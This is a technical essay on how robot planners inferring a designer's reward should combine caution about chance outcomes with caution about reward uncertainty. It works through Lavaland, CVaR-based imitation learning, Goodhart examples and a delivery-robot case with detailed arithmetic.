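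Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, but Alice's training map never contained lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other as target. Two harder versions had no terrain indicators, and the robot received 50 noisy readings per cell. Alice's proxy was worth +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. It came either from a regression on 1,000 sampled readings or from a classifier that covered only the three familiar terrains.

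Each method was scored by the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. With indicators or two sensors, the robot that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case avoided lava much more reliably than one that maximised the proxy. The regression version gave similar results, but the classifier version was considerably harder for every method. The robot that maximised the proxy did worse there because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The robot with a posterior did worse because its inference used terrain that the classifier had already labelled. This made it harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

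Outcome risk played no part in the planning. The general definition of the environment allows moves with random results, but both rules score one path at a time and never average over where the robot might end up. The noise in the readings affects what the robot knows about a cell, not where its moves take it. The rewards are also linear in the feature counts, so the simulated designer doesn't dislike gambles over totals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their planning "risk-averse", but it is cautious only about the reward. Lavaland is good evidence that such caution can keep a robot off unfamiliar ground, but it can't show whether a robot would also respect a designer's dislike of an unreliable bridge.

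### Chance first, caution second

When a plan's outcome is random, it matters whether the robot first averages over outcomes or first takes the worst case over hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis 1 values cell a at 10 and cell b at 0, hypothesis 2 values them the other way round, and a plan leads to a or b with equal probability. The plan's average value is 5 under each hypothesis, so a robot that averages first values it at 5. A robot that first takes the worst case at each cell values both cells, and therefore the plan, at 0. If the alternative were a sure 4 under both hypotheses, only the robot that averages first would choose the plan.

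The two Lavaland rules differ in the same way. A path through both cells is worth 10 under either hypothesis, so the whole-path rule scores it at 10. The per-step rule scores it at 0 because it uses hypothesis 2 for cell a and hypothesis 1 for cell b. It therefore treats both cells as worthless, a case to which the robot assigns zero probability.

Taking the worst case at each cell and then averaging never gives a higher value than averaging under each hypothesis and then taking the lowest average. The worst case at a cell is at most the cell's value under any hypothesis, so the average of the worst cases is at most the plan's average under every hypothesis, and so at most the lowest of those averages. The two values are equal when the same hypothesis is the worst at every cell the plan might reach. This is roughly true when lava is the only unfamiliar terrain, so the per-step rule's mistake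 is hard to notice there.

The two-layer formula must average over chance first, because φ applies only to expected utilities. As a result, a pessimistic robot can have a reason to randomise even when the world is entirely predictable, which can look odd. Going straight to a or straight to b has a worst case of 0, but tossing a coin between them has a worst case of 5.

Yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, and chose their planning method on that basis. They hypothesise that the per-step rule did better because it needs only one sample that penalises each dangerous terrain, and different samples can cover different terrains. The whole-path rule needs a single sample that penalises all of them. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample penalises each of them with an independent 10% chance. Among 50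 samples, the probability that each terrain gets a penalty from at least one sample is about 98%, but the probability that a single sample penalises all three is only about 5%. The per-step rule's excess caution compensates for having few samples. This is a reason to distrust a small sample from the posterior, but it doesn't make the per-step rule's order right, since more samples would also help the whole-path rule.

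### The zero point of each hypothesis

Adding a constant to every option's utility under one hypothesis doesn't affect the inference, as with Alice's paths, but it can change a pessimistic robot's plan. Suppose the robot can take the river road or the hill road. Under hypothesis 1, the river road has a utility of 10 and the hill road 6. Under hypothesis 2, the river road has a utility of 2 and the hill road 4. Each hypothesis has probability one half.

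| Where the robot sets zero | River road | Hill road | Choice by worst case | Choice by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 or 2 | 6 or 4 | Hill | River |
| 5 added under hypothesis 2 | 10 or 7 | 6 or 9 | River | River |
| Hill road counts as 0 | 4 or −2 | 0 or 0 | Hill | River |
| River road counts as 0 | 0 or 0 | −4 or 2 | River | River |

Every row describes the same two hypotheses about what the designer prefers. Utility scales have no natural zero, so she would have no grounds for calling one row right and the others wrong. The shifts don't change which road has the higher average, because adding 5 to both roads under hypothesis 2 raises each average by 2.5. They can change which road the worst-case rule picks. If one road's utility is set to zero under every hypothesis, the rule picks that road unless the other is better under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues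 make the same point with two actions and a shift in the actions' features.

Under milder pessimism with an exponential φ, adding b to the utility of every option under one hypothesis multiplies that hypothesis's contribution to V by e^(−αb). With α = 1 and b = 5, the robot behaves as though the hypothesis had become about 148 times less probable. Averaging has a comparison problem too, because multiplying all the utilities under one hypothesis by ten gives that hypothesis ten times the influence on the average. Both methods therefore need the hypotheses to share a unit, and pessimism also needs them to share a zero.

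Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways to set the zero point for reward. The first gives the robot's starting state the value 0 under every hypothesis, so a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. The second gives the average behaviour from training the value 0, so an unsure robot tries to act as it would have in training. The third subtracts, under each hypothesis, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the paths' rewards, which corrects for how much reward is available in total. The robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis. The training average worked best in their comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and a familiar kind of path was usually available. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation. That seems right, since choosing a zero point means deciding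 what the robot should do when it can't tell what the designer wants. For example, staying put is sensible for a rover near lava but not for a delivery van on a motorway.

### Where later planners put the caution

The whole-path rule is awkward to compute because the worst hypothesis depends on the entire path. The robot can't judge the next step without knowing the rest. Taking the worst case separately for each cell gives an ordinary planning problem with one reward per cell. Later methods differ mainly in whether they use this shortcut.

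Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid it. Their planner computes a plan's expected return under each sampled reward and then maximises

λ × (average over the samples) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst few per cent of the samples. With λ = 1 the robot averages over all the samples, with λ = 0 it uses only the CVaR, and intermediate values blend the two. The robot finds the best plan by solving a linear program, which takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states. Computing time is therefore a weak reason for taking worst cases cell by cell, at least in known, finite environments.

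CVaR is close to the two-layer formula but isn't an instance of it, because the planner resets the threshold σ for each plan. For a fixed σ, CVaR averages a φ that is linear above σ and much steeper below it.

In one experiment, Brown and colleagues had an agent decide whether to replace ageing machine parts. Replacement was expensive, while neglect had a low expected cost but a long tail of very high costs. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set CVaR to the worst 1%. At λ = 1 the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and, as in the coin toss between a and b, randomly chose whether to replace them in the two middle stages.

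Their other experiment tested the effect of the zero point. A demonstrator walked over white cells to an exit and never showed what to do in a corner where the shortest way out crossed red cells. Two versions of the planner had the same posterior and the same caution, but one used each plan's raw return, while the other set the zero point by subtracting the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis. With λ = 0, the version that subtracted the demonstrator's return avoided red completely. The other took a shortcut through one red cell, since white cells might carry a penalty too.

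Brown and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier work in which a robot imitates an expert's attitude to chance. But they describe its settings as reflecting the user's risk aversion, which could cause the confusion their method avoids. A designer's dislike of route G would have to be represented in the reward hypotheses, with the running total included in the state, rather than in λ.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the caution in the same place and measured its effect on performance. They inferred rewards from five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grids, then compared plans optimised for the average reward with plans optimised for the worst tenth of the posterior. Scores were scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best plan under the true reward got 100, though plans could score above 100 when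 averaged over the posterior. With a slow sampler that draws from the exact posterior, pessimism raised the worst-tenth score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average from 112.1 to 107.7. With their own faster approximation, pessimism raised the worst-tenth score from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the error, and lowered the average from 106.4 to 89.6. The approximation was good in the middle of the distribution but poorer in the tail, the only part this kind of pessimism uses.

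The older approximation they tested, AVRIL, was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only about half of the cells. Planning for its average reward scored −22.2 under the true reward, worse than acting at random, while planning for the worst tenth of its posterior scored 36.7. Pessimism helped most where the posterior was wrong, so some of its benefit came from compensating for faulty inference.

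*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also applies caution after averaging over chance, but has no posterior. It takes the worst case over every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. All the candidates have the same mean and the same spread under that policy, which fixes both the zero and the unit. With the mean set to 0 and the spread to 1, a plan's worst-case value is

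r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²),

where A is the plan's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the plan's behaviour departs from the reference. A plan with A = 2 and χ² = 5 is worth about 1.36 if r = 0.9. If r = 0.4 it is worth about −0.12, and the agent would do better to copy the reference policy, which is worth 0.

In experiments on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and language-model training, plans built this way had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference. But r is supposed to measure how good the proxy is, and the experimenters chose it by trying several values and keeping the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. We can't tell from a low r whether the proxy is poor or the engineer is cautious.

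Liampas (2023) takes this shortcut in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, giving each cell a single reward before planning starts. The reward is either the lowest among the sampled hypotheses or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Cells a and b each have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with a multiplier of 0.1 each is worth 2.5 and the path through both is worth 5. But the path's total reward is 10 under both hypotheses, so it has no variance. The robot also asks a person questions about batches of new environments, and the penalty shrinks as the answers narrow the posterior, so the error matters most early on.

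Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, apply caution even earlier, to the weight of each terrain. If the entropy of the robot's probabilities for a weight shows that they are close to uniform, the method uses the lowest value the weight could have. Otherwise it uses the mean. This produces one ordinary reward function, fixed before the robot leaves the laboratory. In a simulated village, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios. A single reward saves computation in the field and makes the robot's choices easier to trace. But an engineer who later finds a heavy penalty on mud can't tell from the reward whether the demonstrators disliked mud or merely never drove on it.

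Other planners apply one caution rule to more than one source of uncertainty. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a posterior over both transition probabilities and rewards, and measures risk with CVaR. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes a planner that maximises the CVaR of the total return and is meant to be robust both to chance and to ignorance of how the world works. If such a planner also received reward hypotheses and combined all the resulting totals in one distribution, it would be a pooled planner, which applies a single caution rule to all variation in value.

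The two cells are enough to distinguish these designs. The table gives the value each design would assign if hypotheses 1 and 2 were the only possibilities and equally likely, and its caution were set to the maximum. For CVaR, considering only the worst half of cases, or a smaller fraction, has the same effect as maximum caution.

| Where the caution enters | Planner | Even chance of a or b | Path through both |
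|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, after averaging over chance | Brown and colleagues; Bajgar and colleagues | 5 | 10 |
| Whole path, with no chance in the scoring | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whole-path rule | Not scored | 10 |
| Each cell | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, per-step rule; Liampas, lowest sampled reward | 0 | 0 |
| Each terrain weight, before planning | Ellis and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
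| All variation in the total at once | Pooled planner | 0 | 10 |

A pooled planner evaluates the path through both cells correctly because the total never varies. It misjudges the even-chance plan because it accounts only for the possibility that the total is 0, and not for the plan's average of 5 under either hypothesis. It also can't treat route G and cargo N differently at any caution setting, because it represents both as an even chance of utility 10 or 0.

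## Worked cases: caution left out and caution counted twice

If a designer values x parcels at √x, that valuation already accounts for her dislike of the risk on route G, the bridge that is open half the time. A pooled planner, which is cautious about both chance outcomes and the reward, lowers G's value a second time. A planner that is pessimistic only about the reward doesn't lower G's value for this risk at all, unless its reward already includes the square root. Either mistake can change which route the robot takes.

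### Four planners, four options

The options come from the delivery example: a sure 16 parcels, a sure 36 parcels, route G, and cargo N. Cargo N is 100 crates, which are equally likely to count as parcels or for nothing. Any planner that uses an outer function φ uses the square root, and squaring the result converts it back to the planner's original units. A square-root φ requires the hypotheses to share a zero, which they do here because both value an empty delivery at 0.

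The pessimistic parcel counter has hypotheses that count parcels, with no curve, and is cautious only about which hypothesis is true. It gives the sure 16 and the sure 36 the values 16 and 36, because taking the root and squaring it again changes nothing when the hypotheses agree. G averages ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 parcels under each hypothesis, so its value is

(½√50 + ½√50)² = 50.

N is worth 100 parcels under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so its value is

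(½√100 + ½√0)² = 5² = 25.

Plain expected utility averages √x over everything, without applying φ. The sure options are worth √16 = 4 and √36 = 6, and G and N are each worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The two-layer planner uses √x for outcomes and applies φ to the expected utility under each hypothesis. The sure options stay at 4 and 6. G has an expected utility of 5 under both hypotheses, and N has 10 or 0, so

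G: (½√5 + ½√5)² = 5

N: (½√10 + ½√0)² ≈ 1.58² = 2.5.

The pooled planner also uses √x, but it lists every combination of bridge and hypothesis and applies φ to the utility in each. For G, the four equally likely combinations have utilities of 10, 10, 0 and 0, so

(¼√10 + ¼√10 + ¼√0 + ¼√0)² ≈ 1.58² = 2.5.

For N the list contains the same four numbers in a different order, so N is also worth 2.5.

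The first row of the table is in parcels and the other three are in utility. The last two columns are in parcels for every row, which requires squaring the values in the utility rows once more.

| Planner | Sure 16 | Sure 36 | Route G | Cargo N | G in parcels | N in parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic parcel counter | 16 | 36 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Plain expected utility | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
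| Two-layer planner | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Pooled planner | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The designer prefers the sure 36 to G, and G to the sure 16. Plain expected utility and the two-layer planner give the same order. The pessimistic parcel counter ranks G first, and the pooled planner ranks it last.

### Caution left out

The pessimistic parcel counter sends the robot to the bridge, an option the designer values at 25 parcels, when the robot could have delivered 36 for certain.

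Increasing the pessimism doesn't help, because both hypotheses value G at 50 parcels, so any φ and the worst-case rule all return 50. The same adjustment lowers the value of N from 25 parcels towards 0. An engineer who has heard that the designer is risk-averse and tests the setting on unfamiliar cargo will see the robot become more careful, and may conclude that the setting works.

The marble game of Grau-Moya and colleagues contains the same case. An agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent between a box that always pays 0 and one whose known payoffs average 0, while an agent that penalises variance picks the first.

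Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the two kinds of caution as two places to put one curved function U. If R is the total reward, the agent can maximise the average over its models of

E[U(R)],

which makes it averse to chance in the outcome, or the average over its models of

U(E[R]),

which makes it averse to doubt about the model. With U a square root and R the number of parcels that count, the formulas are the plain expected utility and pessimistic parcel counter of the table. For G they give 5 and √50, or about 7.07, which convert to 25 and 50 parcels. A robot that needs both kinds of caution needs a curve in both places, and that is the two-layer planner.

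Eriksson and Dimitrakakis concentrate on doubt about the model because they consider it more relevant to reinforcement learning. In their example, driving, they think the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment. If so, leaving out caution about chance matters little there, though it matters a good deal for a robot whose road has an unreliable bridge.

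They also note that once the agent is certain of the true model, the best policy for their cautious agent is the same as for a risk-neutral one. In a grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing slightly in the number of falls. This may be because the agents became less uncertain as they observed more transitions, although the caution may also have been too weak to matter.

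The delivery robot shows why this fading is a problem. Suppose it can take 100 crates over the unreliable bridge, and let p be its probability that crates count as parcels. The pessimistic parcel counter values the trip at

(p√50 + (1 − p)√0)² = 50p².

At p = ½ the trip is worth 12.5 parcels, and the robot sensibly takes the sure 36 instead. Then the designer answers a few questions about crates and p rises. The trip is worth 32 parcels at p = 0.8, just over 36 at 0.85 and about 40 at 0.9, so the robot starts choosing the bridge at around 85% confidence. It has learned from her answers that crates count, but that makes the trip the same as G, which she values at 25 parcels, less than the sure 36. While the robot was in doubt, its caution about the crates hid its lack of caution about the bridge.

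Liampas observed caution fading in this way in his experiments. While the robot was unsure of the reward, his cautious planner took very safe routes that earned much less. The shortfall dropped abruptly once the robot was almost sure what its designer wanted, which was also when a planner with no caution began to perform optimally. The designer in these experiments did not dislike gambles, so this was the right behaviour. If the designer did dislike them, the robot would lose its only reason to stay off the bridge.

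In several designs, the agent's caution disappears as it becomes more certain which model is true. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and maximises expected reward under the worst of those. Suppose its rewards count parcels and its models differ only over whether crates count. When the probability p that crates count is 0.94, the agent values the crates on the bridge at nothing, because it still keeps the model in which they don't count. At p = 0.96, it keeps only the model in which they do, so the trip is worth 50 parcels and beats the sure 36. Its caution disappears in one step rather than gradually. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* applies a risk measure over the posterior to the ordinary average at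 every step. When the posterior narrows to a single model, the risk measure has no effect and the agent maximises the average.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) combines both kinds of caution in a driving experiment. A car has to reach a target, and the short route crosses a hazard that appears only a few times in its data. The car's planner keeps a set of possible crash probabilities, called a credal set, and also applies CVaR, the average over the worst cases, to what may happen. Before the data include a crash, the car avoids the short route because the set is wide. Once the crash probability is known, the set no longer matters, but the planner still rejects the route as too risky under CVaR. A planner with the same CVaR rule but a single best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe until it had enough data on the hazard. The uncertainty here is about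 the odds of a crash and not the reward, but the two kinds of caution still do different jobs at different times. The pessimistic parcel counter has only the kind that fades as data accumulate.

### Caution counted twice

The pooled planner makes the opposite mistake. It values G at 2.5 and 16 sure parcels at 4, so the robot delivers the 16. The designer considers G as good as 25 sure parcels, but the planner treats it as equivalent to 6.25, so it would choose even 7 sure parcels over G.

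The pooled planner applies a square root to utilities that are already square roots, which gives a fourth root. It therefore chooses as a plain expected-utility planner would for a designer who valued x parcels at x^(1/4), although the actual designer values them at x^(1/2). The Arrow–Pratt coefficient rises by only half, from 1/(2x) to 3/(4x), but G's certainty equivalent falls by three quarters because G includes a chance of no parcels and the fourth root is very steep near zero.

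The law of total variance separates what the pooled planner mixes. The variance of an option's utility is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average of the variances within each hypothesis + variance of the hypotheses' averages.

G has a utility of 10 or 0 with equal chances, so its average is 5 and its variance is 25. Both figures are the same under either hypothesis, because the bridge is just as unreliable whatever crates are worth. G's variance is therefore 25 within the hypotheses and 0 between them. N also has a variance of 25, but its utility is certain under each hypothesis, 10 under one and 0 under the other, so its variance is 0 within the hypotheses and 25 between them.

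The designer's square root already accounts for the variance within each hypothesis, which is why G counts as 25 parcels although it averages 50. Deducting more for that variance would count her risk aversion twice. It is less clear that the square root was meant to cover the variance between hypotheses, which is the kind N has.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, turned the split into a planning rule with a separate weight for each part. Their agents minimise costs, so their rule adds a penalty. Written for utilities, it values an option at

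average − √(β² × variance between + γ² × variance within).

They apply the penalty at each time step to an agent unsure how its environment works, but the formula also applies to the delivery options. With both weights at ½, G and N are each worth 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5, as in the pooled planner. With β = ½ and γ = 0, G is worth 5 and N is worth 2.5, as in the two-layer planner. The values match exactly for an even chance of something or nothing, but not for gambles in general.

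So γ should be zero if the reward is √x. If the reward counts parcels, γ can't be zero, because only the penalty can reflect her dislike of the bridge. G averages 50 parcels with a standard deviation of 50, so γ = ½ gives a value of 25, which matches hers. The same γ doesn't match her value for other gambles. An even chance of 64 or 16 parcels has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 24, so the penalty reduces its value to 28, while she would value it at 36. A penalty with a fixed γ is therefore only a rough substitute for her curve, even when her caution is counted once.

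Depeweg and colleagues tested separate penalties for model uncertainty and noise on two simulated control problems, learning from records of a system already in operation. On a benchmark modelled on industrial plant, a policy that ignored risk had high cost and a large gap between predicted and real performance. The best compromise between cost and that gap came from penalising only model uncertainty, with the weight on noise, γ, set to 0. Adding a penalty for noise made the results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best compromises came from γ = 7.5. They explain that the noisy regions are where turbulence strongly affects average cost. They scored policies by average cost and prediction error, so neither result measures a designer's risk aversion. But the best weights differed between the two tasks, and a planner that uses one weight for both model uncertainty and noise can't reproduce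 them.

A planner that pools the two parts will also ask the wrong questions. In a related experiment, Depeweg and colleagues had a model choose which data to collect next, over 150 rounds on three toy problems. Choosing by uncertainty about the model alone gave clearly better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty on two problems, and about the same on the third. For the delivery robot, total variance makes the bridge and the crates look equally worth asking about, since both score 25. But asking the designer about the crates removes all of N's variance, while asking her about the bridge removes none of G's.

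Some engineers deliberately treat risk from ignorance of the environment and risk from chance within it together. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) presents 1R2R, an algorithm for learning from fixed data, motivated by the view that a risk-averse agent should avoid poor outcomes from either source. The design is simpler than combining a separate technique for each, and it performed strongly in many domains. The paper lists adjusting the aversion to each source independently among its future work.

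That motivation is reasonable if the reward is a plain quantity. A pooled planner with parcel-counting hypotheses and a square root applied to every combination values both G and N at (½√100 + ½√0)² = 25 parcels. This is equivalent to expected utility, so it counts the designer's dislike of G once. Someone who replaces the parcel count with √x to represent her better, but keeps the risk measure, counts her risk aversion twice. With CVaR over the worst half of cases, the robot would then value G at zero and prefer a single sure parcel. Double counting can also begin before planning, if the robot learned an overly curved reward from the designer's choices.

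### Hedging that comes from the curve alone

A robot can hedge over which boxes count without any added pessimism. Suppose its van holds 100 boxes, which can be blue or green. Only one colour counts, the robot thinks each is equally likely to be that colour, and its utility is the square root of the number of boxes delivered that count. Taking 50 of each delivers 50 that count either way, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Taking 100 of one colour gives an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which equals the utility of delivering only 25 boxes that count for certain. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore splits the load.

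The robot mixes colours only because of the square root. If it counted parcels with no curve and no φ, 50 of each colour would be worth 50, and at even odds so would 100 of one colour. At a probability of 50.1% for blue, it would fill the van with blue parcels.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) analyses a similar case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard. A robot moves between a left square, a centre and a right square. One hypothesis, with probability 50.1%, gives it a reward of 1 for each turn on the left. The other, with probability 49.9%, gives it 1 for each turn on the right. The best plan is to go left and stay there forever. Although this looks reckless, someone who wanted time on the right, and didn't know in advance which hypothesis would be more probable, would still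 choose a robot that commits to one side, because a robot that alternates wastes turns in the centre.

Armstrong then lets the rewards diminish slightly, so that each further turn on a square earns about 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. The robot also discounts future rewards. As long as it gives each hypothesis some positive probability, its best plan is now to keep returning to both squares forever. He suggests that people fear Goodhart effects partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the problems they analyse use rewards that don't.

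The van example supports his claim. If p is the probability that blue counts, maximizing plain expected utility fills the load with blue and green boxes in the ratio p² to (1 − p)². At 50.1% that means 50.2 blue boxes for every 49.8 green, instead of a full load of blue. At 90% the ratio is about 98.8 to 1.2. The green share gets small but never reaches zero, because the first green box adds so much utility if green turns out to count.

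His earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, does this on a larger scale. People care about 5 known quantities and about 100 others hidden among 1,000 candidates, and the agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising them. If it maximises only the known five, it spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105, it also raises the candidates. With square-root returns, which fit the figure of 14, and equal costs, it would spend about 67 on each known quantity and 0.67 on each candidate, so two thirds of the budget would go to candidates that each have a 10% chance of mattering.

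Armstrong found this too careless with doubtful quantities that are hard to raise, so he changed the utility to the lowest value among the things people care about. When only a few of the doubtful quantities were hard to raise, the agent mostly neglected them and took the chance that none mattered. With 40 of them, it was nearly certain that at least one mattered, and the agent treated all 1,005 quantities as essential. A worst-case rule over the hypotheses would have done so even when only a few were hard to raise. Armstrong's minimum assumes that, for people, plenty of one good thing can't make up for the absence of another, but the agent still averages over its uncertainty about which things people care about.

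A robot can hedge without curved rewards if a good compromise exists. In another of Armstrong's variations, the robot can stand on a square worth 0.7 under the left hypothesis and 0.5 under the right one. With the same probabilities, that square averages about 0.60, against 0.50 for the far left, so a robot with straight-line rewards and no pessimism chooses it.

The amount of hedging also depends on details that the robot may not know. A commenter on Armstrong's post worries that the exact shape of diminishing returns is hard to infer, and that averaging over candidates will favour those whose returns diminish slowly. This happens in the van example if x blue boxes are worth √x when blue counts, and x green boxes are worth x when green counts. At even odds, the robot takes a quarter of a blue box and 99.75 green ones. If the value of green is rescaled to x/10, so that both scales run from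 0 to 10 over a full load, the robot takes 25 blue and 75 green. Armstrong proposes this kind of rescaling in reply, but concedes that each standard method introduces small distortions.

### Whether N pays once or twice

When the robot can mix boxes, an outer φ increases the hedge that expected utility already produces. At p = 0.9, the two-layer planner loads about 94.9 blue boxes and 5.1 green, compared with 98.8 and 1.2 under plain expected utility. The worst-case rule loads 50 of each at any probability short of certainty. φ has a large effect on cargo N, which allows no mixing. A plain average of parcels would value N at 50. The square root reduces that to 25, and φ reduces it further to 6.25.

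Some people say the last reduction counts the designer's caution twice. They argue that her curve already covers every gamble she faces, including a load that may or may not be worth something to her. She would trade 25 parcels for an even chance of 100, and it makes no difference to her whether the outcome depends on a bridge or on a question about crates. On this view, von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument applies, and φ makes the robot choose options that are worse by her own standard. Armstrong takes a view of this kind in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, where he argues that any good reason for extra conservatism can go into the weighted mix of utility functions instead.

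Others call it a separate charge. The designer drew her curve by comparing sure amounts with known chances of 100 parcels, and nobody asked her how a robot should treat its own ignorance of her wishes. A robot acting on a poor guess about her may deserve less trust than a bridge with a known record, and *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* raises the worry that its probabilities aren't calibrated. In the model of Klibanoff and colleagues, where a separate function v values bets on which hypothesis is right, a fourth root for v makes N worth

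(½ × 100^(1/4) + ½ × 0)⁴ = 6.25 parcels

in a single step. N never passes through 25 on the way, so on this account it pays once, at a higher rate than G does.

Both descriptions produce the same number, so we can't choose between them by arithmetic. They differ over what the designer's curve covers. The square root has already halved the 50 parcels that might seem too generous for an uncertain load, so φ doesn't start from a risk-neutral value. Case 2 isn't ambiguous, because the designer has told us what G is worth to her, and 6.25 parcels is the wrong answer.

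### Three checks

An engineer can run three tests on a planner without settling the dispute over N. In the first, she gives one hypothesis probability 1 and offers the robot gambles over outcomes. With the doubt gone, the robot should value each gamble exactly as the designer would if that hypothesis were true. Plain expected utility and the two-layer planner still value G at 25 parcels. The pessimistic parcel counter values it at 50 because it leaves out the designer's risk aversion, and the pooled planner values it at 6.25 because it counts that risk aversion twice. She should repeat the test for each hypothesis and include unfamiliar cargo on the bridge as well as parcels, since doubt about the cargo hid the parcel counter's mistake.

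She can also keep the posterior and remove chance from the outcomes, so that the bridge is always open. Any caution the robot then shows is about the reward or comes from the curve. The pessimistic parcel counter and plain expected utility become the same planner, because both average the square roots of whatever counts, and they value N at 25 parcels. The two-layer and pooled planners also match each other, valuing N at 6.25. A simulator without chance therefore can't reveal a missing or doubled penalty for outcome risk, however many unfamiliar terrains it contains. It does measure φ, because a value for N below 25 parcels means that somebody has chosen extra caution about the reward. The engineer should be able to find out who chose it and why.

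In the remaining test, the engineer asks the designer what sure amount she considers as good as a given gamble, and compares her answer with the robot's. The test works best with gambles that weren't used to fit the curve, because a wrong curve can still match her answers to the ones that were. For example, the interviewer drew a square root for the designer who weights a chance p as p² because it matched the answers used to fit it.

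The choice of gamble also matters for detecting caution that has been counted twice. The square-root designer values an even chance of 64 or 16 parcels at 36 parcels, and the pooled planner values it at about 34, a gap that could be mistaken for noise in her answers. With 300 parcels already delivered, she values G at about 48 more parcels and the pooled planner at about 47, and both would send the robot to the bridge. G is a better test at the start of the day, when nothing has been delivered and there is a real chance of ending with nothing, because she then values it at 25 parcels and the pooled planner at 6.25.

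When asked to value cargo N, the designer will usually answer 100 or 0, because she knows whether crates count. Either answer removes the doubt that the engineer wanted to put a value on.

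## Learning how risk-averse the designer is

The square root in the delivery robot's reward came from an interview about gambles. Most robots have to learn from other evidence, such as a written proxy, choices between pairs of behaviours, or a record of someone doing the task. That evidence reflects the designer's attitude to gambles only if she faced gambles when she produced it.

### Why sure outcomes reveal nothing about risk

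Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a buzzy restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The buzzy restaurant takes no reservations, and both diners think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate goes to the buzzy restaurant, and Kate books a table at the mediocre one. If both restaurants guaranteed a table, both diners would pick the buzzy one, and an observer couldn't tell them apart from their choices.

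Designers who value x parcels at x, √x or x² all prefer 36 to 25 and 25 to 16, because all three functions increase with x. They disagree about route G, which they value the same as 50, 25 and about 71 guaranteed parcels, respectively.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of this for tasks with many steps. They model a person who maximises the average utility of her total reward. In a deterministic environment, her best plans are those with the highest total reward, whatever increasing utility function she has. Lavaland was deterministic, so no number of Alice's demonstrations there could have shown whether she dislikes gambles.

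Some methods seem to infer a curve from sure choices anyway. They assume that people choose inconsistently, and more so when two options are close in value. Someone who values x parcels at √x sees a difference of 5 both between 0 and 25 parcels and between 25 and 100, so she should make mistakes equally often on the two comparisons. Someone who values x parcels at x should make fewer mistakes on the second. A learner could then infer the curve from the error rates, but only if the same scale governs her mistakes and her choices between gambles. The designer who weights a chance p as p² values every parcel equally. Her mistakes would indicate a straight line, and the learner would conclude that she isn't risk-averse, although she considers G no better than 25 sure parcels.

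### A penalty the designer never had in mind

Even when the evidence includes gambles, a learner with the wrong model of the designer will misread them. Suppose the square-root designer says that she is indifferent between a sure 25 parcels and G. The learner assumes that she maximises the average reward, and it takes 25 and 100 parcels at face value. The only unknown is r(0), the reward for delivering nothing:

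25 = ½ × 100 + ½ × r(0), so r(0) = −50.

The −50 reflects the designer's dislike of the gamble, but the reward assigns it to one outcome, the empty delivery. An engineer who inspects this reward would therefore wrongly think that she considers an empty delivery as bad as losing 50 parcels.

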